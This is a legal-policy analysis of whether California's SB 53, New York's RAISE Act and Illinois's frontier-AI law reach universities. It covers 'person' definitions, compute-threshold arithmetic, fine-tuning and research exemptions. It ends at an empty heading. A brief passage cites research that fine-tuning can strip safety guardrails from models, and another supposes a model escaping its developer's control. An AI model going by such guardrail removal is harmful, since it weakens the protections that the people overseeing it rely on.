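SB 53's whistleblower rules begin at section 1107 of the same code, immediately after section 1106. They protect a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but do not mention public employees. Section 1106 applies only to a list of earlier sections, so it does not cover SB 53's rules.

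An early draft of SB 53 defined "employee" broadly. According to CalMatters, the definition covered contractors, freelance workers, unpaid advisers and board members until the September amendments removed it. So legislators spent some time considering which workers to protect, and public employees are not among those examples.

The California Supreme Court also said in *Campbell v. Regents of the University of California* (2005) that Labor Code provisions generally cover only private-sector employees unless the legislature specifically extends them. SB 53's whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code, so they are the part of the law least likely to bind the university. However, those rules take the term "frontier developer" from the part of SB 53 that contains the transparency duties, and the university should have the same status under both parts. A court that refused to apply the whistleblower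 rules to the university might therefore exclude it from the whole law.

The court could accept that the university is a frontier developer but hold that its staff are not "covered employees", since the *Campbell* principle is about employees. The transparency and incident-reporting duties, which are in the Business and Professions Code, would then still apply.

Even if SB 53 did not cover the university, the general whistleblower law, which SB 53 preserves, would still protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law. But they would not have SB 53's required channel for anonymous internal reports or its specific protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. That protection could matter because, without SB 53, a dangerous training run at the university might not violate any law.

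### The Department of Technology's review

The legislature could settle the question with a one-sentence amendment. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations on SB 53's definitions, first due by 1 January 2027, give it a regular opportunity to do so.

Earlier versions of the bill let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation, so the attorney general might have included or excluded public universities without a new statute. The September analysis explains that the legislature replaced this power with nonbinding recommendations from the department, another change made in response to the bill's opponents.

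Among other factors, the department must consider how well a person can tell before training begins whether the law will apply, and it must aim to simplify decisions about who is covered. Both factors fit the University of California's situation well. At present, the university could know exactly how much computing it planned to use and how much revenue it had, and still not know whether it was a frontier developer. The university could also raise this problem when the department consults academics and governmental entities.

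The department might still decide that the problem is outside its task. The review is supposed to keep the definitions in line with technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards, but whether a public university is a "person" is a legal question that does not depend on them. The instructions for "frontier developer" also focus on whether a developer is at the frontier of AI, not on who owns it. A narrow review could update the computing threshold without resolving the uncertainty about public bodies.

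If the department took up the question, it could recommend adding the University of California by name, as section 1106 does, or adopting the definition of "person" that New York and Illinois use. The second option would give the three states the same definition, but it would leave Stanford covered and Berkeley exempt unless the legislature also added an exception for research. The plan for CalCompute, if the legislature has funded it, is due on the same day as the department's first recommendations. Legislators could therefore decide together whether universities should have safety duties and whether to build a machine on which universities might train large models.

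## Whether a public institution could cross the compute threshold

A university's status as a "person" has no practical effect until the university trains a frontier model, which takes more than 10^26 operations. Some national laboratories have enough computing power to train one from scratch, but a typical university machine would need years. A university could also adapt a model that a company trained above the threshold, which might cost thousands of dollars instead of hundreds of millions. It is unclear under the three laws whether that would make the university a frontier developer.

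### What 10^26 operations takes

AI developers train large models on specialised chips called accelerators. The number of operations in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak operations per second, the share of that peak achieved in practice, and the running time. The share is usually well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

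Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, can do about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 35% of that speed, 10^26 operations would take one chip about 2.9 × 10^11 seconds, or 79 million chip-hours.

| H100s running without a break | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 years |
| 4,000 | 2 years and 3 months |
| 10,000 | 11 months |
| 18,000 | 6 months |
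| 200,000 | 17 days |

Crossing the threshold would take 56 million H100-hours if the chips ran at 50% of peak speed with 16-bit numbers. The three laws count all operations equally, regardless of precision. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so training with 8-bit numbers could cross the threshold in about half the time.

If an H100 cost $2 an hour to rent, the run would cost about $160 million, and each extra dollar per hour would add $79 million. A real training run suggests that this is the right order of magnitude. The Decoder reported that the American start-up Arcee AI trained an open model on 2,048 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips over 33 days for roughly $20 million. Even if every chip had sustained 10^15 operations per second throughout, the total would have been about 6 × 10^24 operations, or one-seventeenth of the threshold.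 Multiplying Arcee's bill by 17 gives about $340 million.

The threshold applies to each model separately, so a university machine might do 10^26 operations over its lifetime for hundreds of research projects without making anyone a frontier developer. To cross the threshold, someone would have to devote most of a very large machine to one model for months.

### The machines that universities have

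The University of Utah's new supercomputer, Redtail, is a good example of what a state university can now buy. It cost an estimated $50 million, including $15 million from the Utah Legislature, and ranked 159th in the world for performance, according to Utah News Dispatch's *University of Utah’s ‘AI supercomputer’ debuts among fastest systems in the world*. Accelerators in the H100's class cost tens of thousands of dollars each. At $25,000 each, the whole $50 million would buy 2,000 of them, which would need about four and a half years to do 10^26 operations. Redtail probably has fewer, since the money also had to pay for the rest of the machine.

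Sharing Redtail would slow a run further. The university has invited researchers to propose "AI challenge projects", and the winners get six months on Redtail. Reaching the threshold in six months would take about 18,000 H100s.

Utah has no frontier-AI law, but other states' laws could still cover its university. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) interprets all three state laws as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states.

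Texas has more computing power. The Texas Advanced Computing Center, part of the University of Texas at Austin, designed its Horizon system around about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell accelerators. Each is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so Horizon could in principle reach the threshold in about 11 months if it did nothing else. That is very unlikely, because the National Science Foundation funds the machine for researchers across the country.

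California's public colleges and universities share an AI computing network, and its largest data centre is at UC San Diego. Frank Wuerthwein, who directs the supercomputer centre there, told CalMatters in November 2026 that only Texas had a larger system, and that both states' systems were much smaller than those of commercial companies.

The training runs that universities have documented are much smaller than the threshold. There is no official register of them, so it is hard to say which was the largest, but one of the larger examples is Marin 32B, an open model that a Stanford-led project released in 2025. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per model parameter per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Marin 32B has 32 billion parameters and was trained on several trillion tokens, which implies around 10^24 operations, about a hundredth of the threshold.

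### The national laboratories

The Department of Energy's laboratories are the only public institutions that clearly have enough computing power of their own to cross the threshold. Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan, in California, has about 44,500 accelerators, and Argonne's Aurora, in Illinois, has about 63,700. If each accelerator did the work of one H100, El Capitan would reach 10^26 operations in about 74 days and Aurora in about 52.

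Those training times are probably optimistic. Both machines run many scientific simulations, and El Capitan is used mainly for nuclear weapons research, so a laboratory would have to displace other work to train one large model. But even at half the assumed speed, either machine could finish training within five months.

The Department is also building more machines intended partly for AI. ExecutiveGov reported that Los Alamos expects to fully deploy its Mission supercomputer in 2027 and another, Vision, in 2028, and that both will handle AI agents as well as conventional scientific computing. Doudna, the next main computer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, will support AI training. Coverage of these laboratories therefore depends less on hardware than on whether they would want to build a general-purpose model and whether state law could bind them if they did.

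Universities may eventually reach the threshold because it is fixed while chips keep improving. Crowell & Moring wrote in July 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations, but that analysts projected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Companies will presumably train most of them. If the states had chosen 10^25 operations, a threshold in the European Union's AI Act, a well-funded university could already reach it. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 H100s could perform that many operations in 11 months.

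### Adapting a model that a company trained

Universities rarely need to train a general-purpose model from scratch, because some companies release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can download and run them. A university can fine-tune one of these models, training it further on a smaller set of examples to make it better at a particular job.

California's public colleges are building assistants on open-weight models. CalMatters reported in November 2026 that colleges were using Chinese models such as Kimi and DeepSeek and American ones such as Llama and Gemma. The most advanced system is TritonGPT at UC San Diego, which has shared parts of its work with Berkeley for BearGPT and with Merced for SCOUT. The state's community colleges want $21 million next year for their own AI network. Cal Poly San Luis Obispo has built an AI data centre with a $3 million donation.

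At $2 per chip-hour, the whole $21 million request would buy only about an eighth of the computing needed to train a frontier model from scratch. The remaining question is whether a college could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a model that had already crossed the threshold.

At least one model that a company has promised to release has probably crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. Elon Musk confirmed in February 2026 that his company xAI would make Grok 3 openly available, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026), which put the number of chips used in its training at about 200,000. That many H100s would reach 10^26 operations in 17 days. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This makes it more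 likely that colleges will soon be choosing among models above the threshold, although similar capability does not prove similar training compute.

Suppose a company used 3 × 10^26 operations to train an open-weight model, and a college then used 10^22 to fine-tune it. By the arithmetic above, the fine-tuning would take eight H100s about six weeks and cost around $16,000.

The college's version of the company's model would be a frontier model, because its total training compute, including the company's training run, is just over 3 × 10^26 operations. But owning or running a frontier model does not make anyone a frontier developer. In California and New York, a frontier developer must have trained a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold.

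On the narrower reading of those words, only the college's own computing counts. The college used 10^22 operations, one ten-thousandth of the threshold, so it is not a frontier developer. On the broader reading, the company's computing also counts toward the college's total, because the threshold's definition includes the original training run. The college would then be a frontier developer however little fine-tuning it did.

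The narrower reading fits the words better, because the company used the 3 × 10^26 operations and it would be odd to say the college did. The broader reading would also make the clause nearly redundant, since anyone who had trained a frontier model would satisfy it automatically. This argument is strong but not conclusive, because the clause would still have some effect on unfinished runs.

The instructions for the Department of Technology's yearly review support the same conclusion, since the term "frontier developer" is meant to apply to developers "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A college that spends $16,000 adapting someone else's model does not fit that description.

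The best argument for the broader reading is that a small amount of fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts 2024 research showing that fine-tuning could remove safety guardrails from both Llama-2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI offered only as a service. If a college removed a powerful model's protections, the public might have as much reason to want a report from the college as from the company that developed the model. A court could also note that the definition of "frontier model" covers changes to "a preceding foundation model" and does not require the developer to have trained that earlier model.

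### What published interpretations say

The closest published discussion of this problem is Curl's (2025) Lawfare article, *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*. He asked whether developers who fine-tune an open-weight model should count the compute used to train the original, and answered that SB 53 "seems to say yes". His answer is less certain than it appears because he relied on the definition of "frontier model" and did not discuss the words "the person has used" in the definition of "frontier developer".

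Curl was uneasy about the result. Airbnb has more than $500 million in revenue and extensively uses Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If it fine-tuned a large enough model for customer service, it might owe the full set of duties although its business has nothing to do with advancing AI. The University of California would be in much the same position. But Curl also saw a drawback in ignoring the original run, because companies such as Cursor and Harvey, which build products on other developers' models, could then offer capabilities near the frontier with little oversight.

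One proposal would count all of the computing but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would probably exclude a university that adapted a model for its own students, though "business" would be an awkward test for a university that trained a frontier model from scratch.

Curl also pointed out that developers do not always disclose how much computing they used, and that Alibaba had not for Qwen. On the broader reading, a college could therefore break the law with no way of knowing that it was covered. On the narrower reading, it would only have to add up its own use, which its computing centre should already know.

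Law firms and policy groups have mostly described the total without explaining whose computing counts towards it. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that both laws include cumulative computing from fine-tuning. Nelson Mullins' compliance guide, *California SB 53*, tells organisations to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate the cumulative computing for each. A university's lawyers might sensibly follow this cautious advice, but it does not show that a fine-tuner has to count another developer's training run.

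California considered a clearer rule in 2024. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, one version of SB 1047 covered a model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune an already covered model. The college in the example would have used about 1/3,000 of that amount. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. This could mean that the legislature wanted any amount to count, but it is at least as likely that the drafters expected the words "the person has used" to serve the same purpose as a threshold.

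Under European Union rules, whoever modifies a model becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification is significant. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 10^26, so the college would again be far below it.

California may clarify its rule soon. Through its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology collected public comments until 1 June 2026 on three definitions, including "frontier model" and "frontier developer". A recommendation to count only a developer's own computing would require only a few words of new text.

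### The Illinois wording

Illinois defines a frontier developer as a person who trains, or starts training, a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of "frontier model". The definition of frontier developer does not include the words "the person has used".

Whether the definition covers the college depends on what "using" describes. If it describes how the person trains the model, the college is not covered, because it trained with only 10^22 operations. If it describes the model, the college is covered, because its version took more than 3 × 10^26 operations in total. The first reading is more natural, since people use computing power and models do not, but the second is easier to defend in Illinois than in the other two states. Crowell & Moring summarised the Illinois definition as anyone who trains a frontier model, which omits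 the qualification.

Since the drafters borrowed most of the Act from the other two states, a lawyer could argue that they dropped the reference to the person's own computing on purpose. But they may just as well have been shortening a clumsy sentence. The omission probably doesn't matter for public universities in Illinois, because they do not seem to be persons under the Act, but it could matter for private ones such as Northwestern, which are.

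### What this would mean for college assistants

Many college AI assistants would not put a college over the compute threshold on any reading of the laws, because building one does not have to involve training. A college can download an open-weight model, rename it, write instructions for it and connect it to a searchable store of campus documents, all without changing the weights. The college is then only a user of another developer's model.

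A college that fine-tuned a model above the threshold would next have to ask whether the result was still a foundation model. CalMatters reported that TritonGPT began as a student project to help the university's IT help desk, and that people then started asking it about other things. A model retrained only to sort help-desk requests might no longer be "designed for generality of output", but one that students could use for anything would still be.

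The duty to publish a transparency report would depend on whether the college had deployed the model to a third party. Students are probably third parties, since they do not act for the institution as staff do. UC San Diego could share a model with Berkeley without deploying it, because both campuses belong to the same legal entity, but sharing it with a community college could count as deployment. This could happen, since the community colleges have named UC San Diego as a partner in their proposal.

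On the broader reading, the University of California would become a large frontier developer as soon as one campus fine-tuned a model above the threshold, if the university counts as a "person". It would then owe the full set of duties, even if the project cost little. Community college districts would be more likely to fall outside the law, because they resemble the school districts that the California Supreme Court excluded from the word "person" in *Wells*.

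The narrower reading avoids that result, but nobody would have to publish a transparency report for the college's version of the model, although the company would have published one for the original. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a critical commentary on the bill, argued that the original developer appeared to be responsible for such changes and proposed adding a sentence to rule that out. But SB 53 requires the report from a frontier developer that is deploying a new or substantially modified model, and the company does not deploy the college's version. If neither has to publish a report, students would have to rely on what the college chose to tell them about its changes.

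## What the research exceptions cover, and whether universities should have them

New York has an exception for academic research, but California and Illinois do not. A university in New York has no duties under the RAISE Act while it does academic research on AI models, however much computing it uses. Illinois has only a narrow rule that makes it easier to share a model with researchers.

New York's exception mainly helps private universities such as Cornell and Columbia. State universities such as SUNY hardly need it, because the definition of "person" already seems to exclude government bodies.

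### What New York exempts

New York State Senate's *Section 1426* (2026) exempts two groups from the whole article it belongs to. One is "accredited colleges and universities in New York state", but only "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. The other is Empire AI, together with "the institute". According to New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024), the institute is a state-owned facility at the University at Buffalo that the Empire AI consortium manages.

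An exempt university is free of every duty in the law, even the light ones. It could release a frontier model without a transparency report, and it would not have to tell the state if the model escaped its control and injured someone. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would not apply to it either.

Because of the words "to the extent", the exception can cover only some of a university's activities. Cornell could be exempt for a research project and still owe all the duties for a model it sold as a product. Empire AI's exemption has no such limit, so it would apply even if the consortium did commercial work.

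The law does not define "academic research". The term might cover only work that researchers intend to publish, or it might cover almost anything a professor does with a university's computers. The Department of Financial Services could settle the question. Its new AI office has broad power to make rules under the law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the New York and California laws.

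The research must also be "regarding artificial intelligence models". Suppose biologists at Columbia trained a general-purpose model on scientific papers to find new drugs. Their research would be about drugs, and the model would be a tool. Columbia could reply that building a model of that size always involves AI research, and a court would probably agree. That reply would be weaker if the biologists only fine-tuned an existing model by a standard method and spent the rest of the project on chemistry.

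### Whom the exception leaves out

Private universities outside New York get no exemption from the RAISE Act, which applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. If Yale published a frontier model that New Yorkers could download, it would probably have to follow the law, while Cornell could publish the same model without doing so. The University of Michigan would probably not have to follow it either, because it is a government body.

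That difference might be open to a constitutional challenge. States generally may not favour their own institutions over those of other states in interstate commerce. The US Supreme Court applied this rule to nonprofit organizations in *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), when it struck down Maine's limit on a property tax exemption for charities that mainly served people from other states. Yale could argue that New York's exception similarly favours local universities. New York could answer that it already supervises the universities within its borders and cannot supervise Yale. Even if Yale won, a court might remove the exception, which would hurt Cornell without helping Yale. Nobody appears to have brought such a case.

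The exceptions also leave out independent research institutes, even when they do the same work as universities. The Flatiron Institute, a private centre for computational science in New York City, is one of Empire AI's seven founding members, according to CNY Business Journal's *New state budget includes funding for the Empire AI consortium*. The other six are universities or university systems. If Flatiron trained a frontier model on its own computers, it would have duties that New York University (NYU) would not have for the same experiment.

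The contractor that runs Brookhaven National Laboratory is not a college either, although Stony Brook University is a partner in it. Federal law mostly determines whether New York could regulate that contractor at all.

A general-purpose AI assistant for students and staff is a campus service, like email, rather than research. If Cornell fine-tuned a very large open-weight model to build one, it could not easily rely on the research exception. It would have to argue instead that only its own computing counts towards the threshold.

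The exception does not mention professors or students, who are legally separate persons from the university. A court would probably extend it to research they do for the university, because protecting Columbia while leaving its researchers individually liable would achieve little. The exception would not cover a professor's start-up.

### How the exception changed

The exception predates most of the law's other provisions. The first version of the bill, New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), already contained an academic exemption in March 2025. The version that passed in June, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), kept it.

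Governor Hochul then negotiated a rewrite. City & State New York (2025) reported that she opened with a text almost identical to SB 53, which does not exempt universities. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final compromise replaced much of the New York bill with California's text but kept several of the bill's important provisions. The academic exemption was probably a deliberate choice, because someone had to add it to Hochul's opening text. It is unclear who asked for the exemption of Empire AI, which was Hochul's own project.

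The Senate passed the amendments 58 to 1, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The exception was unchanged as of 8 August 2026, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1426* (2026).

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt colleges | Any accredited college or university | Accredited ones "in New York state" |
| Exempt work | Academic research | Academic research on AI models |
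| Empire AI | Not mentioned | Exempt, whatever it does |
| Company that buys all rights in a model | Becomes the "large developer" | Does not become a developer by buying |
| Developer's own use of its model | Generally counts as deployment | Does not count as deployment |

The most important difference is the rule about buyers, which came directly after the academic exemption in the June bill. If a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the new owner became the large developer and took on the law's duties. The exemption therefore covered a university's research, but not a company that bought the resulting model and sold it to the public.

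The buyer rule applied only if the seller kept no rights, and universities commonly keep the right to use their inventions for research and teaching. It also applied only when "a person" made the transfer, so it might not have covered a company that bought a model from SUNY.

The amended law has no equivalent. Under the text of the amendments, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, only training a model makes someone a frontier developer, so buying one does not. The nearest provision requires large frontier developers to renew their disclosure statements when ownership of a model changes, but it does not make the new owner a developer.

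This matters most for buyers that have never trained a frontier model. A drug company that bought Cornell's model could use it or sell access to it without any duties under the law, as long as it did no further training. OpenAI, however, is already a large frontier developer. Such developers must publish a transparency report before deploying "a new frontier model", and the wording does not limit this to models they trained themselves.

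### Three ways to share a Cornell model

Suppose Cornell trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations as an academic research project. Cornell's revenue is several billion dollars a year, so without the exception it would be a large frontier developer.

Cornell might publish a paper about the model and put the weights online for anyone to download. Researchers often publish the data and code behind their papers so that others can check the work, and publishing weights serves the same purpose. Cornell would have a good argument that the release was part of its research and that it owed no transparency report. A regulator could reply that many people would use the model for things unrelated to research, but the exception depends on what the university is doing, not on what its users do.

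Cornell's claim to the exception would be weaker once the project had ended. The exception applies while a university is "engaging in" academic research, but Cornell would still be a frontier developer years later because it "has trained" a frontier model. If someone then lost control of the model and it caused a death, Cornell might have to report the incident, and reporting it would be the safest course.

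New York's exception does not exempt Cornell from other states' laws, and Californians could also download the model. Cooley points out that SB 53 has no express territorial limit, although California courts generally presume that the state's laws do not apply elsewhere. If putting the weights online counted as deploying the model in California, Cornell would have to publish a transparency report and a safety framework despite its New York exemption.

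Alternatively, Cornell might license the model to a software company for a fee. The training would still be exempt, but selling access to a model is not research in the ordinary sense, even if the fee pays for a laboratory. Licensing the model would also count as deployment, so Cornell would probably owe the full set of duties. The software company would not be a frontier developer unless it trained the model further, and perhaps not even then. So the duties would fall on Cornell, even though the company might know much more about how people were using the model.

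An outright sale could leave nobody responsible for reporting later incidents. Cornell would have to produce a transparency report when it handed the model over. But a developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models", and Cornell could say that the model was no longer its own. A buyer that had never trained a frontier model would have no duty to report either. The June 2025 bill would have put that duty on the buyer.

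In a joint project with an AI company, the exception would protect Cornell but not the company, which would still have its usual duties if it did some of the training. A regulator might also treat the partnership itself as a developer, because "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", and a partnership is not an accredited college.

If the company instead only paid for the work and Cornell's researchers did all the training, Cornell would be the only developer, and nobody would have duties under the law as long as the work was academic research. A company could exploit this by paying a university to train a model and publish the weights, and then building products on it. The main protection against this is the word "academic", since a regulator could reasonably doubt that a project was academic if the company chose the design, owned the results or could stop the researchers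 from publishing.

### California and Illinois

If Stanford released a frontier model with open weights, SB 53 would require it to publish a transparency report, while Cornell could release the same model in New York without one.

Illinois does not exempt universities from its definitions, framework duties or incident-reporting rules. But in the Illinois General Assembly's text, the definition of "deploy" excludes sharing a model mainly for developing, evaluating or "researching" it. California's definition excludes sharing for development or evaluation, but not research.

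The word "researching" in Illinois's exception covers work that is neither development nor evaluation. Suppose Northwestern trained a frontier model and gave the weights to another university, where researchers wanted to understand how the model stores facts. Under Illinois law, Northwestern would clearly not have deployed the model. A California university that did the same would have to argue that studying a model's inner workings is a kind of evaluation.

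The research has to be about the model itself, so giving chemists access to help them plan experiments would not qualify. A licence that allowed only research on the model would be good evidence that such research was the primary purpose, but an unrestricted download would not. The rule affects only the duties that come with deployment, so Northwestern would still have all its other duties.

Both companies and universities can use the Illinois rule. An AI company could give outside academics early access to an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report. This may help university research more than New York's exception does, because academics are more likely to study a company's frontier model than to train their own.

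### The campaign against the New York bill

Several universities belonged to the AI Alliance, a nonprofit that campaigned against the RAISE Act. Its members include NYU, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon and Yale's engineering school, as well as Meta, IBM and Intel. Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* in The Verge, reported that the group had probably spent $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements against the bill. The campaign began on 23 November 2025 and may have reached more than two million people. The advertisements claimed that the bill would slow an industry that supports 400,000 high-tech jobs.

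It is unclear whether the universities agreed with the campaign. Field asked nine universities whether they knew about it, and none commented. Some had ties to AI companies. Northeastern, for example, had a partnership with Anthropic that gave 50,000 students and staff access to the Claude chatbot. Such ties could give a university a reason to oppose regulation, but they do not show that any university did.

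The bill that the AI Alliance opposed already exempted academic research, but the group argued that this would not help universities much because they depend on companies for models and research partners. In a letter to legislative leaders that June, the AI Alliance (2025) called the bill a "de facto ban" on releasing large open-source models in New York. It argued that developers could not foresee every misuse of a model that anyone could download. On its campaign page, it added that the bill had no exception for companies' own research, so company laboratories might leave the state or stop working with academics there.

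Cameron Miller, a management professor at Syracuse University, made a similar argument in amNewYork's *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*. He wrote that the academic exemption's "ambiguous language" did not clearly protect partnerships between universities and companies. He cited a Google DeepMind and Yale project that had identified a possible new route to cancer treatments. He worried that companies would avoid New York academics if working with them brought new liabilities.

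These were predictions, and neither Miller nor the AI Alliance named a laboratory that had ended a partnership because of such a law. Miller also warned of models waiting for government approval, which the bill did not require. But he was right that the exemption was ambiguous, and even under the amended law, a company considering a joint project with Cornell cannot tell exactly where academic research ends.

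The amendments removed much of what the AI Alliance objected to. The June bill banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and covered some smaller models trained on a frontier model's output. Neither provision is in the current law. A company that trains frontier models must already publish similar documents in California, so a partnership with a New York university would add little to its work. The amendments therefore weakened the case for exempting universities, because the exemption now protects them from a much smaller burden.

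### Whether a university's model should be exempt

Some of the bill's opponents argued that a dangerous model is equally dangerous whoever trains it. The AI Alliance complained that the academic exemption did not address safety concerns that universities' models might raise. Industry and free-market groups went further in a joint letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. "If models are inherently dangerous", they asked, "why exempt any of them?" They concluded that the exemption was an implicit admission that the regulation was unnecessary.

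The letter said the bill exempted Empire AI, but neither the March nor the June 2025 version did so by name. The signatories may have assumed that the exemption for colleges covered it. The final law does exempt Empire AI.

The bill's supporters had evidence of the danger. Material published by the New York State Senate cited the International AI Safety Report, in which a panel of experts warned of AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. This evidence would apply equally to a university's model with the same abilities. But the supporters were mainly worried about large companies. A letter to Hochul from more than 150 parents, which The Tech Oversight Project (2025) helped to organize, supported the bill and criticized lobbying by the largest AI firms.

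The opponents' conclusion does not follow from their argument. A legislature can reasonably exempt people who are unlikely to cause a problem and still regulate those who are likely to. One of the largest documented university training runs used about a hundredth of the computing needed for the law to apply, but that is a poor reason for a complete exemption. The exemption makes little difference if universities never train frontier models, and if one does, the state loses its safeguards when it might need them.

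The best reason for an exemption is that the law might otherwise apply to very small projects. On the broader reading of the computing threshold, a cheap fine-tuning project could subject a university to all of the law's duties. Many professors would probably drop such projects, some of which would be about safety, such as experiments on how easily fine-tuning removes a model's protections.

An exemption for universities solves that problem clumsily, because it leaves out small research institutes and covers a university that trains a powerful model from scratch. Counting only the computing that a developer itself uses would be better. It would protect small projects everywhere, and the remaining duties would apply only to very expensive training runs. A university that could spend $160 million on a training run could probably also afford to write a safety framework.

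It would also make sense to treat the duties differently. There is a reasonable case for excusing academic researchers from ownership disclosures and the regulator's fees, which have little to do with how universities work. The case for excusing them from incident reporting is much weaker. A report is short, is required only when something has gone badly wrong, and is exempt from New York's public records law. The state would have as much reason to know about a death involving Cornell's model as about one involving a company's.

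Narrowing the exception without also changing the definition of "person" would create another inconsistency, because Cornell would have to report incidents while SUNY, which does similar research, would not. From January 2028, New York's AI office must produce yearly reports that include any changes to the law it recommends, and it could raise both issues there. It could define "academic research" sooner through its own rules, but only the legislature could require SUNY to report.

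## Who the developer is on a shared public machine

All three laws put their duties on the person who trains a frontier model, regardless of who owns the computer. This rule is easy to apply when a company trains a model in its own data centre. It is harder to apply on a shared public machine, where one institution may provide the building, another may run the computer, and a third may employ the researchers. A company may also be working with them or training its own model on the machine.

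The most natural reading is that the developer is the institution whose staff design and run the training. On that reading, the host and the operator are like a cloud company, which does not become the developer of its customers' models by renting them chips. This interpretation rests only on the wording of the definition, which no court or regulator appears to have applied to a shared machine.

### How Empire AI works

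Empire AI Consortium, Inc., a not-for-profit corporation, operates Empire AI. Section 361 of New York's Economic Development Law defines "the consortium" as the corporation created to build and manage "the institute", the state-owned facility at the University at Buffalo, a SUNY campus. Most of the researchers who use the facility work for other organizations.

Two of the consortium's ten members are public university systems, SUNY and the City University of New York (CUNY). The other eight are private: Columbia, Cornell, NYU, the Flatiron Institute, Rochester Institute of Technology, the University of Rochester, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Mount Sinai's medical school. Harrison explains in *Institutional member representatives* that the members' representatives meet every week to help direct operations, and that most of them also sit on the corporation's board. The board has 16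 members, 14 of them with votes, according to an Empire AI press release. The state's science and technology agency attends only as an observer, according to Empire AI's *Governance*.

New York State has promised most of the money for Empire AI. *Empire AI Consortium to Make NYS a Global Leader in AI*, from Governor Kathy Hochul's office, described the original plan in 2024: $250 million in state capital, $25 million in SUNY funding over ten years, and more than $125 million from the founding institutions and private donors. StateScoop reported a further $165 million in 2025, including $90 million from the state budget. The total is now more than $500 million, including up to $340 million in state capital.

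Empire AI is building its computers in three stages. The Simons Foundation, a private charity, paid for the first, Alpha, which has supported more than 130 research projects since 2024. The second, Beta, is a $40 million Nvidia system with 11 times Alpha's capacity for training AI. *Expanding Access to Academic Research* (Office of Governor Kathy Hochul, August 2026) announced that Beta was online and that more than 300 projects were waiting to use it. The full-scale facility, Gamma, is due by the end of 2027. *Ground broken for Empire AI site on UB's North Campus* (WXXI News, 2026) reported the groundbreaking for the permanent centre in November.

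Nobody is likely to train a frontier model on Beta. Even if the whole $40 million had been spent on Nvidia's Blackwell chips at $25,000 each, the machine would match only about 4,000 H100s, and a single frontier run would take more than two years. Gamma could make such a run more practical.

### One training run and four candidates

If a Columbia team partnered with an AI start-up to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations on an Empire AI machine, the University at Buffalo, the consortium, Columbia and the start-up would all have contributed to the model.

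The University at Buffalo would have the weakest connection to the model. It provides the site but would not choose the training data, write the code or start the run. It could be a candidate for developer only if its own researchers were on the team, and its status would then depend on whether SUNY is a "person".

The consortium is a closer case because it would control the machine. In New York and California, a frontier developer must have "used" the necessary computing power or intend to use it, and an operator supplies computing power for others to use. Empire AI's published terms of use support the view that the consortium would be a supplier and not the developer. Under those terms, stored data belong to the lead researcher and the project, subject to the policies of the researcher's institution, and Empire AI claims no intellectual property in them. Ownership is some evidence of whose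 model it would be, though it is not the legal test.

Approving a training run is not the same as initiating it, just as a bank that approves a mortgage has not started building the house, even if nobody could have built it without the loan. A regulator could still argue that the consortium's leaders had "initiated the training" of a frontier model, because the run would occupy the whole machine for months and displace hundreds of other projects, so they would have to approve it specifically. The consortium would be the developer if its own engineers trained a model, such as an assistant for all ten members to share.

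Columbia is the natural developer, since its employees would be training the model as part of their work. If SUNY employed the team instead, there would probably be no frontier developer, because SUNY does not seem to be a person under New York's definition. If the team came from the Flatiron Institute, part of the Simons Foundation, the foundation would probably be the developer.

Whether the start-up is a developer depends on what it did. Giving money, data or advice is not training a model. Neither is selling hardware, so Nvidia does not become a developer by selling chips to Empire AI. But if the start-up's engineers wrote the training code and ran it together with Columbia's researchers, the start-up would have trained the model too. None of the three laws limits a model to one developer, so Columbia's research exception would not protect the start-up.

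### When institutions divide the work

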